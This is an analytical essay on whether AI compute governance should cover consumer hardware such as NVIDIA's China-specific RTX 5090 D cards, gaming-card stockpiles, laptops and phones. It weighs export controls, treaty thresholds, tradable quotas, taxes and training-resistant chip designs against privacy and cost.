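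The data-center test is weak because it depends on what the maker says and does, while the buyer decides where the card is used. NVIDIA sells its RTX PRO 6000 in workstation and server editions with the same processor. NVIDIA's driver licence forbids the use of gaming cards in data centers, which supports the claim that the company doesn't market them for that purpose, but buyers can ignore the licence. Buyers can also modify the hardware. Chinese workshops have reportedly added memory to gaming cards and rebuilt them to fit servers, so a card may have more memory than its data sheet lists.

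### The exceptions after November 2026

The November 2026 rule kept the data-center test. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries must still presume that certain advanced chips are "designed or marketed for data centers". Licence exceptions NAC and ACA also appear to remain in force, since Holland & Knight list the exceptions BIS removed as Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, both of which came from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

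But the exceptions now apply in fewer cases. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the new control on foreign data centers allows no licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise. About 1,790 RTX 5090s reach that control's threshold of 12 million TPP. A supplier who knew that a foreign data center would rent more than that many to Chinese companies would need a licence, even though NVIDIA sells the card for games.

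Most exceptions are also unavailable for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and exporting these chips there now requires a licence. BIS's 2024 version of ACA did not cover exports to any of the five. Unless BIS has since widened it, a computer shop in Singapore that orders RTX 5090s may need a licence that it did not need in October 2026. Cards with a TPP below 4,800 are unaffected because they remain outside the control entry.

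### The cards that NVIDIA made for China

The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's best gaming card of 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285. The October 2022 rule did not cover it, because the rule applied only to chips that also had fast links, and the card connects only through a 64 GB/s PCIe slot. When BIS dropped the link test a year later, the RTX 4090 came under the controls.

NVIDIA responded with the RTX 4090 D, which has 11% fewer processing units than the RTX 4090 and a TPP just below 4,800. It later made a similar variant of the RTX 5090, the RTX 5090 D, which has as many processing units and as much memory as the original but a 29% lower advertised AI speed. NVIDIA left the graphics hardware unchanged, so a gamer would barely notice the difference.

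| | TPP | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D | about 4,710 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

The United States then barred the RTX 5090 D as well, according to Lautier, in *La Chine refuse la RTX 5090D V2*, and NVIDIA made a third version, the V2, with a quarter less memory. A limit on memory bandwidth seems a better explanation for this than the TPP thresholds, since the RTX 5090 D was already below 4,800. The V2's bandwidth is 1,344 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s that Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers as the limit in April 2025. This is fairly good evidence that the reported limit was real and that BIS applied it to gaming cards too.

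The V2 met the American limits, but Chinese customs put it on a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Lautier adds that customs told shippers and retailers to expect no more import permits, which left the weaker RTX 5080 as the best gaming card NVIDIA could sell in China.

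Whether China formally banned the V2 is disputed. Colorful, a Chinese company that builds cards around NVIDIA's chips, said in June that China had never banned it (Mujtaba 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Colorful was then launching a new V2 model, so it had a reason to reassure customers, but it would also know whether it could still get the chips. By November, compliant cards were running short in China, as were rented chips abroad, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing 2026). An unannounced restriction on imports would fit both accounts.

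### A 2024 forecast of stockpiling

Chinese AI developers used the V2 partly because they couldn't get NVIDIA's stronger chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had examined this possibility two years earlier. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* is a forecast from 2024 of how many high-end gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035. It simulates three scenarios:

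- In the baseline, buyers import cards legally and avoid buying so many that the United States tightens its rules.
- In the "massive investment" scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because BIS would react, and uses it as an upper bound.
- In the "improved enforcement" scenario, they have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of the cards.

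IAPS concludes that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce the number by roughly a factor of three.

IAPS estimates that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Matching a data-center chip with gaming cards might still be cheaper, because IAPS puts the price of a high-end card at less than a tenth of the chip's. At that price, three cards would cost under 30% as much as one chip, and five would cost under half, not counting the extra servers, electricity and engineering. The cards' driver software is also unsuitable, and they are too bulky for normal server racks, but IAPS expects that a large engineering effort could solve such problems.

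The stockpile would be enough to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly, but not to keep up with the leading developers. It would probably provide at most a fifth of the computing power of China's domestically made AI chips. IAPS therefore advised BIS to keep the data-center distinction for now, since nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't game. It also wanted BIS to monitor the flow of cards, refuse the licence exception for any future card well suited to large AI jobs, and eventually replace the distinction.

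BIS has kept the distinction so far. The bandwidth limit that apparently led to the V2 also resembles IAPS's advice about unusually capable cards, although BIS seems to have aimed the limit at the H20 and similar chips.

IAPS expected demand for gaming cards to depend mainly on China's own chips, and also on smuggling and rented computing power. Renting became a major route. Huawei's sales have also grown, and Lautier cites an expected rise of at least 60% in 2026, but developers were still using gaming cards in May of that year. None of the three scenarios considered that the Chinese government might refuse the cards. If the reported ban is real, Beijing did more in one day to limit legal imports of the V2 than American enforcement had done.

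The performance gap has widened faster than IAPS expected, at least as measured by TPP. An H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090. NVIDIA's B200 has more than five times that of an RTX 5090 and about seven and a half times that of the V2. This doesn't refute the estimate for 2035, because TPP doesn't measure actual training speed and few Chinese companies can buy a B200. But the wider gap makes a stockpile of legal cards look less useful for catching up with American developers. The forecast of quantity is harder to judge, because press reports show that developers use the cards but not how many they have.

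### The case for exempting consumer chips

Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer chips, provided governments make reasonable efforts to limit the chips' usefulness for large-scale computing and to prevent any one buyer from stockpiling them.

They expect stockpiling to be conspicuous, and more so the larger one buyer's share of all gaming cards. Intelligence agencies and data center inspectors would probably notice a government or a big company using the cards on a large scale. This argument is convincing for very large stockpiles, because a million RTX 5090s draw up to 575 megawatts before cooling, and a site with that much power is difficult to hide.

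Smaller purchases would be harder to detect. For example, 4,700 RTX 5090s have about the same 16-bit processing power as 1,000 H100s and draw under 3 megawatts. Satellites can't reliably identify a data center that small. If shops sold a million such cards a year, the buyer would need less than 0.5% of them and could spread the orders over many shops.

Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. The chance of finding at least one diverted card is:

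1 − (1 − share diverted)ⁿ, where n is the number of cards checked

If a distributor diverted 1% of its cards, checking 100 of them would have a 63% chance of exposing the diversion, and checking 300 would have a 95% chance. If it diverted 0.5%, checking 300 would have a 78% chance. The method is cheap, but it assumes the documents are genuine, and a government that wanted the cards could arrange for false documents.

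They also argue that there are too few consumer cards for a stockpile to matter much. This does not fit well with IAPS's upper estimate of a million RTX 5090s, which would have the 16-bit processing power of about 212,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak, they could in theory complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten weeks, if their slow links allowed it. At IAPS's lower estimate of a few hundred thousand cards, the run would take most of a year. The argument therefore depends less on the number of cards than on how hard it is to gather them, power them and make them work together.

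Aarne and Petrie point out that restricting new gaming cards would do little to hinder criminals, because governments could hardly recall the cards people already own. The slow progress of gaming cards supports this argument. An RTX 4090 from 2022 has 79% of the TPP of an RTX 5090 from 2025, so a criminal who needs ten cards can buy used ones instead of new ones.

This argument is weaker when the buyer needs 100,000 cards, because that many used ones would be hard to find without driving up prices. It also becomes self-fulfilling, because each year that governments exempt consumer chips adds to the stock they can't recall. That growing stock could instead be a reason to restrict the most powerful cards early.

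### Should desktop AI cards count as AI chips?

In the treaty commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It, however, one author tentatively expects a treaty to count the desktop cards NVIDIA markets for AI as AI chips and control them. The author estimates that these cards often come within a factor of three of data-center chips on most measures. The draft treaty would leave such questions to its technical body.

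The workstation edition of the RTX PRO 6000 has a TPP of about 8,000, half the H100's, and 96 GB of memory, more than the H100's 80 GB. Fourteen of these cards would exceed MIRI's memory limit. It would be odd for an agreement to register the H100 but ignore a card like this because it is used in a workstation.

The author made this remark in reply to a critic of the commentary, which had argued that controls on AI chips would hardly affect the public because such chips are tens to thousands of times as powerful as the main processors of ordinary computers. The critic objected that a ban would affect gaming cards first, and that these are much closer to AI chips in power. The author conceded that the difference between an H100 and a top gaming card is probably less than tenfold, but defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a measure of what a treaty would cost. The author considered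 a ban on the best gaming cards tolerable, but thought banning laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. The author guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times as good at AI as most laptops. Its TPP is about 18 times that of the MacBook Pro in the table.

Counting top gaming cards as AI chips would not necessarily affect someone who owns one. Under MIRI's draft, 37 RTX 5090s in one place would stay below the limit. An internet café or animation studio with 40 would have to move them into a declared facility, which would defeat the purpose of a café. But the draft also calls for governments to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a purchase of three RTX 5090s would exceed that by TPP.

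Exempting the cards would also create a problem, because MIRI relies partly on price to keep unmonitored groups of chips small. The V2 sold for about $2,299 in China, so 54 of them would cost about $124,000, a quarter of the price of 16 H100s, and have slightly more processing power and memory. They would train a model more slowly, since they have no fast links and run at half speed in the usual 16-bit mode, but a small company could afford to add enough cards to make up the difference.

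The two positions follow from different aims. Aarne and Petrie want to govern only the most advanced models, so they can tolerate a few thousand unregulated cards. MIRI's cap on unmonitored groups of chips is low enough that a few dozen cards matter. Under an agreement with such a cap, an exemption for the RTX 5090 would be hard to justify. Laptops and phones would be much easier to exempt, because their low processing power and slow links make them poor at training despite their memory.

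### What one machine can run

Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could use consumer chips for fine-tuning and inference, as long as flexHEGs prevent them from obtaining powerful models. But some fairly capable models are already public.

OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token. OpenAI reported that it came close to o4-mini, its reasoning model from that April, on standard reasoning tests. At roughly 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 65 GB. That is too large for an RTX 5090, but it fits on a DGX Spark or a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, with plenty of room for long conversations. If each token requires reading about 3 GB of weights, the DGX Spark can generate at most about 90 tokens per second and the MacBook Pro about 180.

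The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needs about 14 GB of memory, so it fits on any of the gaming cards in the table above, including the V2 that Chinese developers were using in 2026. A phone with 16 GB could barely hold it alongside the phone's other software. In 2026, a consumer machine can therefore run a model that reasons step by step, without a data center or an internet connection.

Limits on training do very little about this. OpenAI reported that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100s. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban a training run. Sixteen H100s would need 15 years for it. But suppose a laptop runs the finished model at 50 tokens per second, day and night, for a year:

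2 × 5.1 × 10⁹ operations per token × 1.6 × 10⁹ tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about one six-hundredth of 10²² FLOP, the lowest training threshold in any of the proposals. A limit on training could have prevented OpenAI from making the model, but one person using it would go undetected under any limit on training or clusters.

Fine-tuning is almost as hard to detect. Training gpt-oss-20b on another ten million tokens is enough to change how it behaves and takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. An RTX 5090 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak could finish in about 45 minutes. The job fits in the card's 32 GB of memory if it trains only a small set of added weights.

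A memory cap below 65 GB could prevent a single machine from running the larger model, but video editors and engineers buy laptops with more memory than that for their ordinary work. Even with such a cap, someone could connect two smaller machines and split the model between them. A training limit can still keep later, more capable models off home computers if it takes effect before anyone trains them and publishes the weights.

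## Options if consumer computing grows quickly

Exempting phones and laptops from an agreement is safe only while nobody could secretly gather enough of them to train a leading model. Plan A, a recommendation the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, initially exempts them and proposes measures in case people come to own much more computing power than they do now.

Plan A's reporting thresholds apply to companies. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), governments would first collect declarations from companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, they would account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that is about 6,600 RTX 5090 gaming cards or 158,000 phones, far more than any household would own. AI 2027's *Compute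 Forecast*, an earlier study by members of the same project, counted only chips above a certain TPP as relevant to AI.

The case for leaving consumer devices alone rests on the project's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reports this figure. Alexander is sympathetic to the plan and contributed some of its text, as he explains in the blog's *Introducing Plan A*, but he is not one of its authors.

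### What the 5–10% estimate depends on

Alexander gives the result without the calculation, but the number of devices must depend on these quantities:

devices needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per device × share of the peak achieved × seconds)

One set of hypothetical inputs gives a result in the same range. Suppose people own six billion phones and computers, and the average device can perform 15 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose also that training a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as the largest training runs so far, and that the devices work on it for 100 days at 1% of their peak speed. Training would then require about 390 million devices, or 6.4% of the total.

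A data center running at 40% of its peak could finish the same job in 100 days with about 146,000 H100s. The 390 million devices have 40 times as much theoretical processing power, but most of it would go unused because phones slow down when they get hot, their owners switch them off, and they communicate over home or mobile connections.

Consumer devices have too little memory to hold a large model. Epoch AI describes model parallelism as a way around this. Each device stores only part of the model, but the devices have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout the training run. Other methods need much less communication. According to Epoch AI, a recent version of DiLoCo that also compresses its updates puts 100 times less strain on the network than the simplest form of data parallelism.

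The result is very sensitive to such improvements. If the devices reached 4% of their peak performance instead of 1%, the run would need only 1.6% of them. It would need 19% if they worked only at night, for eight hours, and 64% if the model took ten times as much computing. The project's 5–10% is therefore a rough estimate, and it will change as methods improve and leading models grow.

The estimate is reassuring about phones and ordinary laptops, but not about the best gaming cards, because it averages over very different devices. A million RTX 5090s would be less than 0.02% of the six billion devices, but they could finish the run in about nine months if they reached 10% of their 16-bit peak.

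### Why a secret effort is implausible

Astral Codex Ten concedes that the Chinese government might just be able to enlist 5–10% of the world's computers, but argues that it could not do so secretly. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had a little over two million devices at its peak in March 2020. The hypothetical training run would need almost 200 times as many, which supports the argument.

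Even if all the devices were in China, hundreds of millions of owners would have to install the software or receive it in an update. Their batteries would drain faster and their phones would run hot for months. If each device sent just one gigabyte a day, network operators would have to carry an extra 390 million gigabytes daily. Security researchers routinely examine suspicious software, and one of them would need only a single copy to discover what it was doing.

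Instead of relying on the devices' owners, a government could buy the devices itself. At $300 each, 390 million phones would cost about $117 billion. The 146,000 H100s that could do the same work would cost about $6 billion at $40,000 each. Smuggling data-center chips would therefore be cheaper for the government, even at several times the normal price.

### If the consumer stock doubles or grows tenfold

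If the model and the training methods stay the same, the share of devices needed falls in proportion to the computing power that people own:

| Total consumer computing power | Share needed | Devices needed if growth comes from more devices | Devices needed if growth comes from faster devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 5–10% | 300–600 million | 300–600 million |
| Twice today's level | 2.5–5% | 300–600 million | 150–300 million |
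| Ten times today's level | 0.5–1% | 300–600 million | 30–60 million |

Faster devices are the greater concern because they reduce the number that someone would have to collect. More devices of the same speed only make it easier to collect a given number unnoticed. Better algorithms would reduce the number needed further, and a breakthrough could do so without warning. However, a reply to a critic in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that new designs that work with far less computing than leading models have been rare.

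The project suggests acting if production of consumer hardware is on track to roughly double. Astral Codex Ten expects that doubling in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, which implies about 8% a year. This trigger looks cautious, since a secret project would still need at least 150 million average devices when the stock had doubled. But redesigned chips take years to develop, and the old ones stay in use for years after that, so a government that waited until the stock had grown tenfold would be far too late.

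The main concern in Plan A is a much faster increase, in which AI and robots cause an economic boom. In its scenario, real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032. If consumer hardware grew at that rate, production would double in less than two years and reach ten times its current level in less than six. At 8% a year, a tenfold increase would take about 30 years.

The need for these measures therefore depends on a disputed economic forecast. Hamamoto cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who seriously doubts that 50% growth in one year is realistic. The disagreement matters less if governments wait for evidence of the boom before acting, because explosive growth in consumer computing should show up clearly in economic data, as one commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out.

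### Tradable quotas on ordinary chips

One of the project's options is "cap-and-trade", in which a government sets a maximum quantity, issues permits that add up to it and lets companies trade them. Governments already use such schemes to limit carbon emissions. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which describes an arms race for graphics processors, applies the idea to AI.

Plan A also includes permits for AI computing and robots in general. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032. In their summary of an interview with the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox write that countries would use cap-and-trade to limit growth to one doubling a year. The proceeds would pay for a citizens' dividend. A quota on phones and laptops would extend this scheme to products it would not otherwise cover.

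Regulators would have to decide whether to require permits per device or per unit of TPP. If every device needed one permit, companies would use their permits for the most powerful and profitable devices, and total computing power could keep rising. Permits per unit of TPP would avoid this. At a hypothetical price of one cent per unit, permits would cost $2.80 for a phone with a TPP of 280, $9 for a laptop with a TPP of 900, and $67 for an RTX 5090.

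A quota on sales doesn't directly limit the number of devices in use. If companies sell 3 billion devices a year and each one lasts four years, the number in use settles at 12 billion. If people respond to higher prices by keeping their devices for six years, it settles at 18 billion. The quota also doesn't prevent one buyer from collecting a large share of the devices, so governments would still need to check who was buying in bulk.

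The project would exempt chips that cannot usefully train AI, so makers could avoid buying permits by redesigning their products. A laptop maker that paid $9 per machine for permits would switch to an exempt chip if the change cost less than $9 per machine, provided customers liked the new machine as much. As demand grew, permits would become more expensive and more makers would switch.

### Taxes until redesigned chips are ready

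Astral Codex Ten also describes a temporary tax that would hold demand at about its 2034 level until manufacturers had redesigned their chips. Alexander stresses that laptop buyers would pay the tax but would not need a licence.

A tax adds a known cost to each device, but the government can't be sure how many devices people will still buy. A quota fixes that number, at an uncertain extra cost to buyers. Suppose buyers want 20% more devices than the government considers safe. If a 1% higher price reduces sales by about 1%, the government has to raise prices by 20%, or $160 on an $800 phone. If buyers respond half as strongly, it has to raise them by 44%, or about $350. The government would have to guess the right tax rate and correct it after seeing the sales figures.

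The tax could become very high during the kind of boom that would justify it. If demand grew by 50% a year and redesigning chips took three years, buyers would want about 3.4 times as many devices by the time the new chips were ready. Under the first assumption about buyers, the $800 phone would have to cost $2,700 to keep sales from rising. If incomes had grown as fast as demand, people could afford that price, but they would have no more devices than before despite being much richer.

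Alexander also writes that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year, and argues that nobody would therefore notice if registration and inspections made AI chips a few percent more expensive. But falling prices also weaken a tax. A 20% tax on the purchase price would raise the price of performance only to where it was about six months earlier. To limit total computing power, the government would have to tax performance itself and keep raising the rate.

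A quota suits the purpose better than a tax because the danger depends on the amount of computing power, but a tax is easier to introduce quickly because most countries already collect sales taxes on electronics. Either one would be a poor permanent solution if the boom continued, so the plan depends heavily on redesigned chips.

### Chips that cannot usefully train AI

A redesigned chip would have to run games, video calls and finished AI models while being nearly useless for training. The simplest approach would be to limit its links to other chips. Regulators could ban special high-speed ports on consumer devices, which would make a warehouse full of them less useful for training, but they could hardly slow down the ordinary internet connection. A phone that can stream video at 25 Mbit/s has a connection 25 times faster than Scher and Thiergart would allow a pod of 128 data-center chips.

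Limiting memory on consumer devices would not solve the problem either, because model parallelism lets devices with little memory work together on a large model. It would also prevent their owners from running good models at home.

Chipmakers could also make their chips less general. A finished model runs well with 4-bit numbers, but training usually needs more precise arithmetic for the small corrections to the weights. A maker could therefore build AI circuits that handle only low-precision numbers or, in the extreme case, build one finished model permanently into the silicon. Limiting chips this way is easier for phones than for gaming cards, because the units that calculate light and shadow in a game are programmable and perform precise arithmetic. Someone could train models on those units even if the card had no AI circuits.

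The third possibility is to restrict chips to approved software, as makers of game consoles do. The maker signs each approved program with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signature before running it. The maker would sign games and finished models but not training software. The chip could keep its full speed, but the owner could run only programs the maker had approved. If someone found a flaw in the check or stole the key, every device with that lock might become usable for training.

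In 2021 NVIDIA limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, but the limit did not last. This is only one case, and a company acting alone has less power than governments that control the factories. But mining should be easier to recognise than training, because it repeats a fixed calculation. Training consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as running a finished model, so it would be hard to distinguish the two with a lock based only on the arithmetic.

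Even under a perfect ban on training, consumer devices could still generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs and send them to a small hidden data center that adjusted the weights. Generating these attempts is ordinary inference, so blocking them would mean restricting inference too, which would burden users much more.

Regulators would also need to define what counts as a redesigned chip, since the exemption from quotas would be valuable. Chip designers could game the definition by making a chip that barely passed the test while keeping as much AI performance as possible. IAPS warned of similar gaming with definitions of consumer chips. Inspectors could measure how fast each new chip trained a standard model, but better software might make the chip faster after it had passed.

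### What redesigned chips would cost their users

People who only play games would probably lose the least. Games can use trained models to sharpen graphics or write characters' lines, and a redesigned chip could still run those models. Small studios and hobbyists who train their own models would have a harder time. A software lock could stop players from running modified games.

Researchers would lose more. A student with one gaming card can now train a small model, change a line of the program and try again without asking anyone. With redesigned chips, the student would have to rent time in a registered data center, which might cost little but would require an account and perhaps approval. Many experiments in physics and biology also use gaming cards for calculations unrelated to AI. Less general chips could slow these calculations, and locked chips could block them until the chipmaker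 had signed the program.

A robot could use a redesigned chip to recognise objects and plan its movements with a model that had already been trained. To adjust that model after learning that a floor was slippery, it would have to send the data to a data center and download an updated version. This would be inconvenient for a factory robot and impractical for one without a reliable connection.

Private AI at home depends heavily on whether the chip blocks only training. Brookings' *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* compares a shift of AI towards personal devices to the move from mainframes to personal computers. Mainframe users worked at terminals that depended entirely on a central machine, which limited who could take part. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) argues for the same shift on economic grounds, saying that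 the country should use the idle AI circuits already in millions of American laptops alongside its data centers.

Both arguments are mainly about running models, so a chip that blocked only training would preserve most of the benefits. But its owner could no longer fine-tune a model on private letters or medical records without sending them elsewhere. If regulators also restricted inference, people would again depend on central machines, and the idle circuits that Hazy Research wants to use would be much less useful.

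Plan A would also limit private AI by stopping companies, from 2030, from training new models whose weights anyone can download. Existing models would remain legal, and according to Astral Codex Ten nobody would search people's computers for them. But home computers would run increasingly outdated models, even if their chips had no restrictions. This could matter more to people who want private AI than a redesigned chip would.

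### The dispute over surveillance

Critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the rules would require chip factories, large customers such as Google, and data centers to register and admit inspectors. He compares this to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state. He guesses that the chip industry would go from about average to among the most heavily regulated 5% of industries. A chip expert he consulted expected a similar result.

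The comparison with these medicines works for data-center chips but less well for consumer devices. Pharmacies record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read, and a similar database of everyone who bought a laptop would be what the critics fear. Alexander's reply is convincing on this point, since the quotas, taxes and redesigned chips in Plan A do not require such a database. Governments would apply them to manufacturers or at the point of sale.

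He also argues that the Trump administration imposed comparable rules in January 2026 and hardly anyone objected. These rules include checks on customers and on the customers' own customers, and tests by an independent laboratory. But they apply only to companies that want to sell certain chips to China. Plan A would cover all large buyers, including those in the United States, so the fact that few people objected to the January rules does not show that Americans would accept Plan A.

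A software lock would also restrict personal freedom, even without surveillance, because a locked laptop would not run some programs. Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised this objection on behalf of people who run servers and workstations at home. Scott Alexander's reply hardly addresses it, because the lock would still restrict the owner even though the factory installed it. A quota or a performance tax would be less intrusive, since an owner who paid more could still use the chip for anything.

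*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection, about data centers. Under Plan A, governments could physically tap the connections of the machines that run AI models and read the traffic. According to the essay, this would give them access to almost everything if most of the economy runs on AI. Plan A does provide for "zero data retention", under which companies do not store customers' conversations, but by the essay's account only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about one for every 80,000 people, would have the full guarantee. Another 100 million would have a weaker, "probabilistic" guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none.

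The rules fall on data centers, but that does not answer this objection, because people's conversations with AI take place there. In reply to the essay, one of Plan A's authors said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on new downloadable models and with much more computing under zero data retention. The author also argued that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI, but acknowledged that a plan to halt frontier development might be less worrying.

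The first part of that reply is more useful because it suggests a way to reduce the conflict. If people can run good models on their own devices, monitoring data centers threatens their privacy less. An agreement could let redesigned chips run any finished model and allow companies to publish new models below a certain level of ability. This would give up some control over misuse, since nobody can recall a model after its release. The essay's concern would still apply to anyone who needed a more capable model than a home computer could run.

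### Countries outside the agreement

A country that stayed out of the agreement could keep buying ordinary chips unless members controlled exports. Members could apply the quota at the factory, so that a phone needed permits wherever its buyer lived. Astral Codex Ten argues that controlling the supply of AI chips would be easy because the few companies and factories that can make them are in the United States, China or countries under their influence. Consumer chips would be harder to control because many more companies design them and older factories can make the simpler ones. But the processors that matter most, the most powerful ones in phones and laptops, also need advanced factories.

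Second-hand devices are a larger gap. When members switched to redesigned chips, their citizens would replace billions of old phones and laptops, which traders could buy cheaply and ship abroad. Governments could pay people to hand in old devices, or at least the fastest models, for recycling, though this would be expensive.

The danger from a single country would still be limited at first. A country of 100 million people with 150 million devices would have only 2.5% of the hypothetical six billion. Even if its government used all of them day and night, the training run described earlier would take over eight months. If the devices were ten times as fast, about a quarter of them could complete the run in 100 days. A government with enough control over its citizens to use that many devices might then succeed, although foreign intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing.

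Plan A would give other countries a reason to join. According to Hamamoto, the United States would get 35% of the permitted computing power and robots, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. Most of that 45% would go to countries with nuclear weapons, data centers or chip factories. A country with none of these would gain less from joining, but it would have to import all of its chips from countries that had joined.
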